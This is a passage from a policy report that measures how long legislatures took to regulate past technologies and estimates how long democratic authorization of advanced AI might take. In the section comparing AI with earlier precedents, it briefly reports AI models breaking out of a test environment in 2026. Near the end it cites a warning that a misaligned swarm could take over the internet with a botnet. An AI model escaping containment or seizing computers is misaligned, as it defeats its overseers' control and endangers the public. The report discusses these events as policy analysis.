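| Swedish computer records | 2y 10m | 2y 10m | 2y 10m |
| German stem cells | 3y 7m | 3y 7m | 2y |
| British recombinant DNA | 4y 1m | 4y 1m | 4y |
| Australian stem cells | 4y 1m | 4y 1m | – |
| European online safety | 5y | 5y | 2y 4m |
| Canadian stem cells | 5y 4m | 5y 4m | 14y 5m |
| European modified crops | 5y 10m | 5y 10m | 3y 5m |
| West German genetic engineering | 6y | 6y | 6y |
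| British online safety | 6y | 6y | 6y |
| British drug testing | 6y 11m | 6y 11m | – |
| US federal records | 9y 6m | 9y 6m | 9y 6m |
| European AI | 9y 8m | 9y 8m | 6y 2m |
| British embryo research | 12y 4m | 12y 4m | 8y 4m |
| West German drug testing | 2y 7m | 14y 9m | – |
| British computer records | 15y 1m | 15y 1m | 14y 2m |
| US frontier AI | 10y 9m | over 12y | over 3y 7m |
| US stem cells | – | over 28y 1m | – |
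| US recombinant DNA | 2y 7m | over 52y 5m | over 51y 10m |
| US company records | 53y | over 61y 6m | over 61y 6m |

Five cases began with a shock, two with the atomic bomb and three with thalidomide. The table below gives the medians and ranges with and without these five, leaving out open cases for now.

| Lag | All finished rows | Without the shock rows |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm to first binding rule | 5y (5m to 53y) | 5y 7m (2y 1m to 53y) |
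| Alarm to statute | 5y 2m (5m to 15y 1m) | 5y 4m (2y 1m to 15y 1m) |
| Start of inquiry to statute | 4y (1y 7m to 14y 5m) | 6y (1y 7m to 14y 5m) |

The first two lags are close because in 19 of the 20 finished rows the statute was also the first new binding rule.

The five shock rows have a median of 15 months from alarm to statute, but they range from 5 months in the United States to almost 15 years in West Germany. Removing only the three fast ones would make shocks look more reliable than they are. Removing all the shock rows raises the median from inquiry to statute by two years, even though only two of the 15 rows that record this lag are shock rows, so that median deserves little weight.

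### Counting the laws that never came

The Kaplan-Meier method estimates how long something takes even when some cases haven't finished, so it can include the four open cases. Researchers already use a related method to study legislation. In *Divided Government and Delay in the Legislative Process*, Tyler Hughes and Deven Carlson (2015) counted a failed bill as lasting until the end of its two-year Congress. *Legislative Funneling in Hawai'i* (2026) applies survival analysis to bills in a single state session.

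At the start, none of the 24 cases has a statute, so the share without one is 100%. Each time *d* of the *n* cases still under observation get a statute, that share is multiplied by (*n* − *d*)/*n*. A case that still has no statute when its observation ends is dropped from *n*, which leaves the share unchanged.

| Months after alarm | What happens | Rows under observation before | Share still without a statute |
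|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | US drug amendments | 24 | 95.8% |
| 12 to 64 | ten more statutes | 23 | 54.2% |
| 70 | European modified crops | 13 | 50.0% |
| 72 | two statutes | 12 | 41.7% |
| 83 to 116 | three statutes | 10 | 29.2% |
| 144 | US frontier AI leaves, still open | 7 | 29.2% |
| 148 | British embryo research | 6 | 24.3% |
| 177 | West German drug testing | 5 | 19.4% |
| 181 | British computer records | 4 | 14.6% |

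Until month 144, the share of cases without a statute is a simple proportion, because no open case has left the count. After that, each new statute lowers the share by more because fewer cases remain. The last three open cases are all older than 181 months, so the share stays at 14.6%.

The median is 70 months (5 years 10 months), the point by which half the rows have a statute. Dropping the open cases shortens the median by eight months but changes the slow end of the distribution much more.

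| | Open cases included | Open cases dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Median from alarm to statute | 5y 10m | 5y 2m |
| Three quarters have a statute after | 12y 4m | 6y 11m |
| Still without a statute after ten years | 29% | 15% |

The Kaplan-Meier median is six years without the shock rows. It is also six years if the two sets of British regulations count as open cases rather than statutes.

The method assumes that an open case is as likely to get a statute as any other case that has waited as long. That is doubtful for recombinant DNA, since Congress let the subject drop as the reasons for a law weakened. All four open cases are American, so the long tail may describe Congress better than legislatures in general.

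Congress could still legislate on AI, the newest open case. The FRONTIER Act, the main bipartisan bill on frontier AI, dates from 23 July 2026, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a report that the bill's Democratic sponsor was still rewriting it. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) warns that many AI proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle. If Congress passed a law in December 2028, the lag would be 14 years and the median for all 24 rows would not change.

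The sample surely misses some laws that passed quickly. On 18 December 2015 President Obama signed a spending law with a rider that stopped the FDA from considering applications to modify the human germ line. Spivak and colleagues trace the rider to new gene-editing tools and their use on human embryos, which scientists first reported that same year. Adding one row with a lag of less than a year would leave the Kaplan-Meier median at 5 years 10 months, but adding several would lower it.

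### Moving the starting point

Denmark's lag depends almost entirely on the starting date. The country passed its genetic engineering law about two years after June 1984, the starting date also used for the German and European rows, and twelve years after the Berg letter of July 1974. Either date is defensible, because the letter concerned laboratory experiments and the law mainly concerned releases into the environment.

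American atomic energy moves much less. The lag is one year from Hiroshima and two from the first committee on postwar control.

Dating all three European genetics rows from the Berg letter would raise the Kaplan-Meier median from 5 years 10 months to 6 years 11 months. This one decision about when Europeans first had reason to worry changes the median more than dropping the open cases does.

### Where the time went

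Seven cases have dates that allow a split into inquiry, waiting, and drafting and voting. Inquiry covers expert bodies and formal consultations. Waiting covers months when no inquiry was sitting and the government had published no bill, including any delay before the first inquiry. Drafting and voting starts when a bill becomes public, because the records rarely show when officials began writing it, so some private drafting is counted as waiting.

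| Case (months) | Inquiry | Waiting | Drafting and voting | Implementation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British embryo research | 35 | 101 | 12 | 9 | 157 |
| British computer records | 51 | 102 | 27 | 40 | 220 |
| Canadian embryo law, from 1989 | 49 | 79 | 45 | 0 | 173 |
| European AI | 24 | 52 | 40 | 48 | 164 |
| British online safety | 18 | 25 | 29 | 21 | 93 |
| West German genetic engineering | 31 | 30 | 11 | 1 | 73 |
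| British stem cells | 15 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 26 |
| All seven | 223 | 395 | 169 | 119 | 906 |

Waiting makes up 44% of the total time, inquiry 25%, drafting and voting 19%, and implementation 13%. The first two British cases account for half of the waiting, but without them waiting is still the largest part, at 36%. About 100 of the 395 months of waiting came before any inquiry began. For most of the rest, ministers already had a report or the results of a consultation.

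Implementation periods are short in most of these rows, but they are longer in recent digital laws, including American state laws on frontier AI. The Illinois legislature passed its bill on 29 May 2026, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit rules start a year later (DLA Piper, 2026), 19 months after the legislature's vote.

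### Ordinary inquiries, bills and citizens' assemblies

Inquiries into new technologies have been fairly quick by British standards. The six in this comparison with a known start and end (Younger, Lindop, Warnock and Donaldson in Britain, the German commission on genetic engineering and the Canadian royal commission) took between 14 and 49 months, with a median of about 26. *Public inquiries*, from the London think tank the Institute for Government, puts the average for completed British public inquiries launched since 1990 at just over three years. The shortest of these took 45 days and the longest 13 years and three months. Statutory inquiries took twice as long as others on average.

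British public inquiries have been getting slower. *Aftermath of public inquiries "being neglected", warns Institute for Government* (Kirkaldy, 2017) reported that one in seven inquiries since 1990 had taken five years or more. Solicitors Journal's *Public inquiries* cites a House of Lords committee's finding that, as of November 2024, inquiries that had reported in the previous five years had taken nearly five years on average. The Law Gazette reports that the government has since given the average as five years.

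Most of these inquiries investigate a past event and may have to assign blame. Their chairs must let people answer criticism before publication, and police investigations can delay them. A committee on embryo research has none of these problems, so two years seems a more realistic comparison than five. Inquiries also take time to set up. The inquiry into the death of the former Russian agent Alexander Litvinenko ran for 18 months by the dates in the National Audit Office's *Investigation into government-funded inquiries* (2018), and the Institute for Government says a third of its time went on preparation. Inquiries in New Zealand, which reformed its system, now take 18 months on average, according to another Institute for Government article.

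Hughes and Carlson analysed more than 2,200 major American bills from 1949 to 2010. *How party polarization makes the legislative process even slower*, their summary of the study, estimates that a bill takes about 60 days longer when different parties control Congress and the White House. They give no overall average. Their example of a slow law is the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance reform, which took 187 days from introduction to signature while one party controlled both. McMahon's atomic energy bill took 224 days and Kefauver's drug bill about 18 months. Sixty days is less than a third of any of these times, but the study counts only from a bill's introduction, so it leaves out the years before a bill is written.

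In the seven cases broken down by stage, the median time from published bill to statute was 27 months, compared with an average of 20 months for recent EU laws. Bills on new technologies seem to take longer than ordinary ones, but not by enough to explain lags of a decade.

Public deliberation takes less time than either. Danish consensus conferences took about six months, and the Cambridge review board took four and a half. The Irish Citizens' Assembly considered abortion over five weekends between October 2016 and April 2017, according to the Council of Europe. A parliamentary committee then recommended a referendum in December 2017, and voters removed the constitutional ban on 25 May 2018 by 66.4% to 33.6%. The president signed the amendment on 18 September, according to the reference page *Ireland abortion referendum 2018*, and the Act allowing abortion followed in December.

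| Stage in Ireland | Months |
|---|---|
| Citizens' Assembly | 6 |
| Parliamentary committee and its report | 8 |
| Preparing and holding the referendum | 5 |
| Amendment and Act | 7 |
| First weekend to statute | 26 |

Ireland took 26 months, well under the four-year median from inquiry to statute for the technologies. Irish voters had argued about the abortion ban since they put it in the constitution in 1983, so the assembly did not have to introduce them to the subject. But changing the constitution required a referendum, which none of the technology laws needed.

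## Whether these timetables tell us anything about advanced AI

Half of the 24 cases had a statute within six years of the alarm. Anyone who wants to apply that figure to advanced AI has to accept four claims:

1. Past lags mostly reflect how legislatures and ministries work.
2. Those institutions still work in much the same way.
3. AI raises the same kinds of question as the earlier technologies.
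4. A decision on AI will therefore take about as long.

### Whether legislatures have a speed of their own

Stem cells are the fairest test of whether a technology determines how long societies take to legislate, because five countries faced the same discovery in the same month. The time they took still differed by years, so the technology can't have determined it.

The time Britain and the United States take to legislate varies too much between subjects to suggest that either has a natural speed. Britain took 15 months to legislate on atomic energy and 15 years on computer records. Congress passed the drug amendments in five months but still has no general privacy law for companies. The same stages recur, as does the long wait between a report and a bill, but the length of that wait seems to depend on how much ministers want a law, which varies with the subject.

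Formal procedure has changed little, at least in the EU, where first readings take about as long as they did two decades ago. But the people who make the decisions may be changing. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* says the executive branch and the companies are building American AI governance between them, with "no treaty, no charter, and no vote". In the summer of 2026, the heads of the three leading American AI companies published proposals that together amounted to a system of rules. A statute could pass on the usual schedule after companies and officials had already made the main choices.

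### Recombinant DNA and embryo research as precedents

In 1974 a small community of scientists could halt its own work, and public grants paid for most of that work. Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* reports Berg's later observation that those scientists mostly worked in public institutions, so they could meet and voice their opinions, while most AI scientists work for companies. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* makes the same comparison and adds that the Asilomar scientists were partly trying to head off legislation. That motive is easier to see in AI, where companies have signed a voluntary accord while Congress considers binding rules.

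The evidence on the two technologies has also moved in opposite directions. By 1978 hundreds of studies had found no harm from recombinant DNA, and the case for a federal law weakened as Congress waited. In 2026 AI models broke out of a test environment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that by October the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on easily measured tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If more evidence like this appears while Congress waits, the case for a law will grow stronger, and the failure of the 1978 bills will be a poor guide to what Congress does.

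Embryo research is still a popular comparison with AI, though it posed a moral question more than a safety one. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that Verity Harding's book *AI Needs You* uses IVF as one of its three precedents, with the space race and the internet. Parliament could write a 14-day limit into law because embryos develop at the same rate every year, and scientists could not keep one alive that long anyway. By contrast, GPT-4 had probably passed the EU's computing threshold for systemic risk before legislators adopted the AI Act. The British debate is a better precedent for deciding whether anyone should build superintelligence at all, which also can't be settled by measuring risk.

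### The nuclear analogy

Writers on AI turn to nuclear history more than to any other precedent for catastrophic risk. Hatz found that the 43 works she reviewed mostly agree on how AI differs from nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons need physical material that inspectors can look for, while AI is software. Governments controlled the early nuclear work, while companies lead in AI. Hiroshima also produced a shared sense of danger that AI has not.

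She argues that the analogy is still useful. It supplies concepts, such as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", the idea that rival states might deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to attack each other's AI infrastructure. It also shows which plans have failed before and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. These uses don't require the two histories to move at the same speed, so her defence of the analogy doesn't support using the nuclear timeline to predict AI's. She also reports the objection that nuclear history is a single case, and suggests that which part of it is most relevant may change faster than researchers can study it.

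RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that most nuclear proliferation crises were disputes about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay, and that states adopted the safeguards they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. This weakens a common objection to comparing AI with nuclear technology, which is that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses and AI has none. Negotiating such a line takes time, and for AI the negotiations have hardly started.

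In *We've Been Here Before*, Aidinoff and Kaiser recommend comparing AI with several technologies at once because none is a perfect match. One of their examples is the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1939 asked colleagues to stop publishing results on nuclear fission. He had no means of enforcing this, and when papers did disappear from the *Physical Review*, Soviet physicists took their absence as confirmation that a weapon was possible. Another is the lie detector, which American judges began rejecting as evidence in the 1920s. Those rulings did not restrict its use elsewhere, and by 1983 employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year.

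The two historians conclude that self-policing by researchers has rarely, if ever, been enough once a technology leaves the laboratory. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and puts more weight on agreed norms and on partnerships between government and industry. Both positions fit the recombinant DNA case, in which scientists wrote the guidelines and a city council passed the first binding rule.

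### Why AI might go faster

Two of the quickest cases started with a draft law or a regulator already in place, and AI has both. Kefauver had a bill before the thalidomide story broke, and Britain had an embryo regulator before anyone isolated human embryonic stem cells. Congress now has several frontier AI bills, California has a law in force, and the European AI Office can already fine developers. But drafts don't always become law, and Congress passed none of its 14 bills on recombinant DNA.

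Concern about AI also crosses party lines, and Democrats and Republicans have sponsored several of the bills together. But the federal privacy bill of 2022 had support from both parties too and never reached a floor vote.

Visible incidents could matter more. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that people judge what is possible too much by the current political climate. He thinks political will could shift dramatically as AI changes people's lives and evidence of danger accumulates, and he cites the Allied mobilisation in the Second World War to show what societies can do when they feel threatened. He is more optimistic about domestic rules than about international agreements, though still fairly pessimistic. Events in the summer of 2026 give his view limited support, since companies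 paused some of their work but Congress passed nothing.

AI could speed up the paperwork. A model could have sorted one Australian Senate committee's 15,000 submissions in a day. But inquiry, drafting and voting took up only 43% of the total time in the seven cases with detailed dates, so halving the time spent on them would have shortened those cases by about a fifth. Most of the rest was waiting, and an official who can write a bill faster can still decide not to introduce it. Carlsmith makes a similar point about restraining AI, which he calls an especially political problem and therefore harder to hand over to automated labour than technical research.

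### Why AI might go slower

Companies compete with one another and the United States competes with China, so people object to every proposed restraint on the grounds that a rival will go ahead. Carlsmith disputes the common view that this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his invented example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If your rival is racing, you have a reason to race as well. If your rival is holding back, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may not be worth that. Both countries racing and both holding back are therefore stable outcomes, and legislators who assume that China will race make a race more likely. The example depends on both governments believing in the danger, and Carlsmith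 accepts that one that doesn't will probably race anyway.

The older cases show that foreign competition can lead a country either to regulate a technology or to loosen its rules. Competition probably helped Britain pass its data protection law in 1984, because companies stood to lose business without one. In 1993 it helped persuade German politicians to loosen their genetic engineering law.

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that research stopped in one country often does not move to another, because innovation depends on a few places with the right people and capital. Its examples include American nuclear power, research on altering the climate, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. *The History, Epistemology and Strategy* adds that people probably underestimate how often societies hold back, because technologies that nobody deployed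 are hard to study. Restraint sometimes fails, as when the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing a treaty against them. The successful halts are good evidence that restraint is possible, but many came about through stricter regulators or reluctant researchers, without a vote on whether to stop, so they are weak evidence about how long that decision takes.

Companies that make money from a technology have both a reason to fight rules on it and the means to do so, as in the disputes over high-frequency trading and data protection. No comparable industry existed for recombinant DNA until the bills in Congress were already failing.

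The companies also hold most of the expertise. In 1976 the residents of Cambridge could visit the laboratories and hear two Nobel prizewinners argue against each other in public. In METR's study of Anthropic, the estimate that about 80% of the speed-up came from the company's own AI rests on evidence that Anthropic mostly redacted from the public version, so a legislator has to trust METR's judgement. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, doubt that governments can quickly build enough expertise to judge these systems. They would make developers prove that their plans keep the risk within acceptable limits, as aircraft makers must. Officials would then not need to find every danger themselves, but they would still need to know enough to spot a bad argument.

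### Eighteen doublings

AI also changes while legislators write laws about it. METR measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. By recent estimates, the time horizon doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double about 18 times during a six-year legislative process.

| Doubling time | Doublings in six years | Growth in task length | A one-hour task becomes |
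|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 18 | about 262,000 times | about 130 working years |
| 131 days | about 17 | about 109,000 times | about 54 working years |
| 7 months | about 10 | about 1,250 times | about 7½ working months |

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. METR's note on the limits of its method (2026) puts the long-run doubling time at six to seven months. The gap between seven working months and 130 working years comes entirely from the choice of doubling time. Even Britain's 26 months for stem cells would cover six and a half doublings at the faster rate, or growth of about 90 times.

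There are good reasons not to take the larger figures literally. The past trend seems fairly secure, but its continuation is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons of individual models were much less certain. Four reasonable models fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts, according to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*.

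Counting doublings also treats them as equal steps, which they may not be. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

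In its note, METR calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because its test tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. It also warns that a model with a 50% success rate can't simply take over the work. Horizons on tasks that require looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks.

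In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI to argue that real work is messier than the tests. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months in one company is a short record, but this kind of evidence matters most to a legislator.

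METR's November update suggests the same. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially, but that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

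These doubts make the change smaller but don't eliminate it. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a definition written at the start of a six-year process would describe models about ten doublings behind the frontier. Legal thresholds also become outdated because the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls, halving roughly every eight months by an estimate Carlsmith cites. After six years at that rate, a developer would need about one five-hundredth of the original amount, so a dangerous model could fall far below a threshold that would once have covered it.

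Legislators could wait until the technology settles. *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (Internet Governance Project, 2025) calls it a fallacy to think that regulators can foresee and prevent the problems of a complex technology by acting early. The European crop directive of 1990 supports this view, since legislators did not foresee the demand for labels. Britain's embryo Act of the same year counts against it, because Parliament gave ministers a way to extend the law to research that nobody could yet do. Bengio and colleagues want rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches set capabilities and relax if progress slows. Legislators could then debate the conditions before anyone knew when they would be met, although someone would still have to measure the capabilities, which METR finds increasingly hard.

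### What carries over

European and American legislators are already going through the same stages with AI. The causes of delay also carry over. The dispute over federal override, for example, has recurred from recombinant DNA to frontier AI. Ministers are also likely to put off any subject that divides their own party.

Interim measures are still valuable, but they may not last as long for AI as they did for earlier technologies. Britain's voluntary licensing of embryo research held for six years while ministers hesitated. The closest equivalent to research grants as a means of controlling AI is probably advanced computer chips, which only a few companies can make. Carlsmith calculates that if the leading developer paused and algorithms kept improving at the recent rate, a rival with a tenth of the computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about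 four and a half. He expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, but automated research could speed them up. A pause that relied on chips alone might therefore stop working before a legislature of median speed had finished.

Lags within a single country varied too much for six years to serve as a forecast for AI, and nothing in the sample changed as quickly. The record is more useful as a check on optimistic plans, because only two of the 24 cases had a statute within a year of the alarm, and in both the work had begun before the alarm.

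## How much time democratic authorization of AI development might need

How long a legislature needs to decide about AI depends on what it wants to authorize. Letting an official switch off a dangerous model for a month requires less public consent than letting companies build systems that outperform people at nearly everything. A legislature could pass an emergency statute, or it could hold an inquiry and then legislate. It could also add wide public deliberation and a working regulator to the inquiry and legislation, which this report calls full authorization.

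### What each procedure would legitimate

In an emergency statute, legislators give powers to a minister or agency and settle the details later. The AI Kill Switch Act now before Congress would work this way. Such a law could justify temporary orders, like stopping one training run, but not a permanent policy, because members would have voted on who should act in a crisis, not on what companies may build. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a government could partly remedy this by convening a citizens' assembly before any emergency to limit what officials may do when nobody has time to deliberate.

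An inquiry followed by a statute could justify lasting duties, such as licences and compulsory safety tests, because legislators would have heard the evidence and the public could read it. But whoever writes the inquiry's remit decides which questions it covers, a complaint the Greens made about the German commission on genetic engineering. An inquiry full of engineers could easily study how to build AI safely without considering whether to build it.

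Only full authorization would give a legislature a good claim to have decided whether anyone should build superintelligence, a choice that affects everybody and may be irreversible. The regulator matters because conditions on a permission mean little until somebody can check that they are met. Even then, Congress would represent only Americans, and people elsewhere would share the risk without a vote unless their own governments joined an international agreement.

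### Adding up the stages

The earlier technologies give a fast example and an ordinary length for each stage.

| Stage | Fast (months) | Ordinary (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 14 (Donaldson's group on stem cells) | 26 (median of six inquiries) |
| Public deliberation | 3 (EU citizens' panel, 2026) | 6 (Danish conferences, Irish assembly) |
| Consulting and drafting | 3 (McMahon's atomic energy bill) | 11 (British consultation and White Paper on embryos) |
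| Bill to statute | 11 (German Genetic Engineering Act) | 27 (median of seven laws) |
| Statute to working regulator | 1 (German Genetic Engineering Act) | 9 (median of seven laws) |

The EU panel brought together about 150 randomly selected people for three sessions over three months, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. They gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on subjects including AI, civic education and crisis planning. A panel that had to understand frontier AI well enough to judge it would probably need longer.

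Some stages can overlap. Citizens can deliberate and officials can draft while an inquiry is under way, and a future regulator can prepare while the legislature debates the bill, as German officials did in 1990.

| Procedure | In sequence (months) | With stages overlapping (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency statute | 1 to 10 | 1 to 7 |
| Inquiry and statute | 28 to 64 | 25 to 53 |
| Full authorization | 32 to 79 | 26 to 54 |

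The lower figure for an emergency statute comes from Britain's ban on cloning babies, which took 19 days. The upper figures come from the atomic energy law of 1946, which was enacted ten months after Truman asked Congress for legislation and seven months after McMahon introduced his bill. Legislators who want a new agency to hold the powers should allow more time, since the Atomic Energy Commission didn't take over from the Army until five months after the law was enacted.

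Public deliberation and a regulator add 4 to 15 months if the stages run one after another, but only about a month if they overlap. Lack of time is therefore a weak reason to leave the public out. Overlap can go wrong, though, as when Britain's GM Nation? debate closed before the scientific evidence was in. A citizens' panel should see at least a draft of the expert findings before it finishes.

These sums rest on a handful of cases and assume that nobody waits between stages, so the ranges describe governments that want a law.

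### The embryo law on a shorter timetable

Waiting accounted for about half the time Britain took to develop and implement its embryo law. The Warnock committee took 24 months, Parliament took 12 months to pass the bill, and the new regulator started work 9 months later, a total of 45 months. But 109 months passed between the committee's appointment and the regulator's first day. The consultation and White Paper account for 11 of the extra 64 months. Counting them as necessary work raises the total to 56 months, which leaves 53 months of waiting.

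A faster timetable might also have produced a different law. If ministers had introduced a bill as soon as the Warnock report came out, Parliament would have debated it in the same year that MPs backed Powell's bill, and might well have banned embryo research. A ban would have been as democratic as Parliament's 1990 decision to allow the research.

People who want strict limits on AI may therefore have reason to prefer a quick procedure. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polls in which 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. Companies might hope that a longer debate would win the public over, as it did for embryo researchers, but another incident like the one at Hugging Face could make opinion harsher.

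### The slowdowns that people have proposed

| Proposal | Length | What a legislature could finish in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new model builds its successors (Amodei, November 2026) | 2 to 3 months | an emergency statute, if the bill is ready |
| Open letter (March 2023) | at least 6 months | an emergency statute, with some luck |
| Extra time for safety work (Amodei, September 2026) | 12 to 24 months | an emergency statute, or a quick inquiry without a law |
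| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | no fixed end | any of the three procedures |

The signatories of the 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months, which is less than half as long as the shortest of the six inquiries. If Congress had appointed an inquiry the week the letter was published, a law could have passed in April 2025 on the fastest overlapping timetable, or in August 2027 at the ordinary pace.

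Amodei suggested the longer period in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. Even two years is a month less than the fastest inquiry and statute took. He also welcomed the extra time for public deliberation, but he was mainly asking how long safety research needed.

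In the same essay he wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The argument is reasonable for safety research but applies less well to legislation. An inquiry of ordinary length that began in March 2023 would have reported by May 2025. The report might have contained little about swarms of agents, but Congress would have had it, and some experienced members, when the incidents of summer 2026 happened.

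Amodei also worried that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. If either man is roughly right, only an emergency statute could pass in time.

The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to each new model separately, giving evaluators time to examine it. The company could continue its other work. Even eight consecutive 90-day waits would take less time than the fastest inquiry and statute did.

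The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025, set conditions instead of a date. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and until the public strongly supports it. It did not specify how to measure public support. An opinion poll would be quick, but the people recruited for GM Nation? shifted their views as they read about the subject. If support has to come from people who have studied the question, the ban would last through a full authorization, which takes between two and six and a half years on the figures above, and scientific agreement could take longer.

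### A global citizens' assembly

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, published in Noema magazine in September 2026, Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, proposed that an assembly of ordinary people from around the world help set the pace of frontier AI development. They compare the races among American companies and between the United States and China to a stag hunt, in which the hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. A hunter leaves to chase a hare only when he stops trusting the others.

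On this view, the companies and governments would slow down without being forced if they had evidence, from a source everyone trusted, that their rivals were slowing down too. The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could provide some of that evidence. But the companies engage those evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, so a rival government has little reason to rely on the results. Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and national governments.

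Randomly chosen citizens can't inspect a data centre, so an assembly would still need evaluators. But it could choose the evaluators and set the thresholds itself, which would remove the conflict of interest. Getting either government to accept its findings would be harder.

Landemore had set out a rough timetable in August, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She would prefer to hold in-person deliberations in as many countries as possible, but doubts that there is time. She therefore proposes starting with a quick consultation and replacing its results as slower work catches up:

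1. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. This could produce a draft within months.
2. People would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators. This would take longer, though she gives no figure.
3. Local and national assemblies would meet over several years, ideally alongside referendums, and a global assembly would confirm, amend or replace the earlier texts.

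No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained weight over decades. It could therefore provide the public deliberation for full authorization, but legislatures would still have to pass laws.

The quick consultation is technically possible. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a week. Landemore acknowledges that answering an interviewer isn't deliberation and that chatbot users aren't a representative sample of humanity. She also cites an investigation by The Economist that found AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries, so a model might distort the answers it summarised. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, thinks democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI. AI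 companies would also be running a consultation on whether to restrain AI companies, which fits badly with the independence that Landemore and Tang asked for a month later.

A smaller assembly in Taiwan, described by Tang, is somewhat encouraging. In 2024 the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask about fraudulent advertisements that used AI fakes, then chose 447 people to discuss the problem in groups of ten. Tang reports that 85% agreed on a package of measures, several parties backed it in the legislature, and advertisements impersonating people fell by 94% within a year. Tang helped run the assembly and is not a neutral source. Few people publicly defend fraud, so agreement also came more easily than it would on superintelligence.

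A possible convener already exists. Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others backed a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly that started in New York in September 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Could a global citizens assembly rebalance the nationalist AI arms race*. The idea has lacked a government willing to commission it and act on the result. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, June 2023) made an early version of the case. The 39 months between that article and the Noema essay would have been enough for a fast full authorization.

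### Whether legislators would use the extra time

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. The comparison is generous, because legislatures don't spend all the time they take to act on deliberation. A slowdown in AI might simply let Congress wait longer, as British ministers did over embryo research, especially if interim measures made a statute seem less urgent.

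One way to speed up legislation is to make delay hurt people who can press legislators to act, as the Kassel ruling did to German industry. A halt to AI development that lasted until Congress voted would give AI companies a similar reason to want a vote, though they would also lobby for a weak law.

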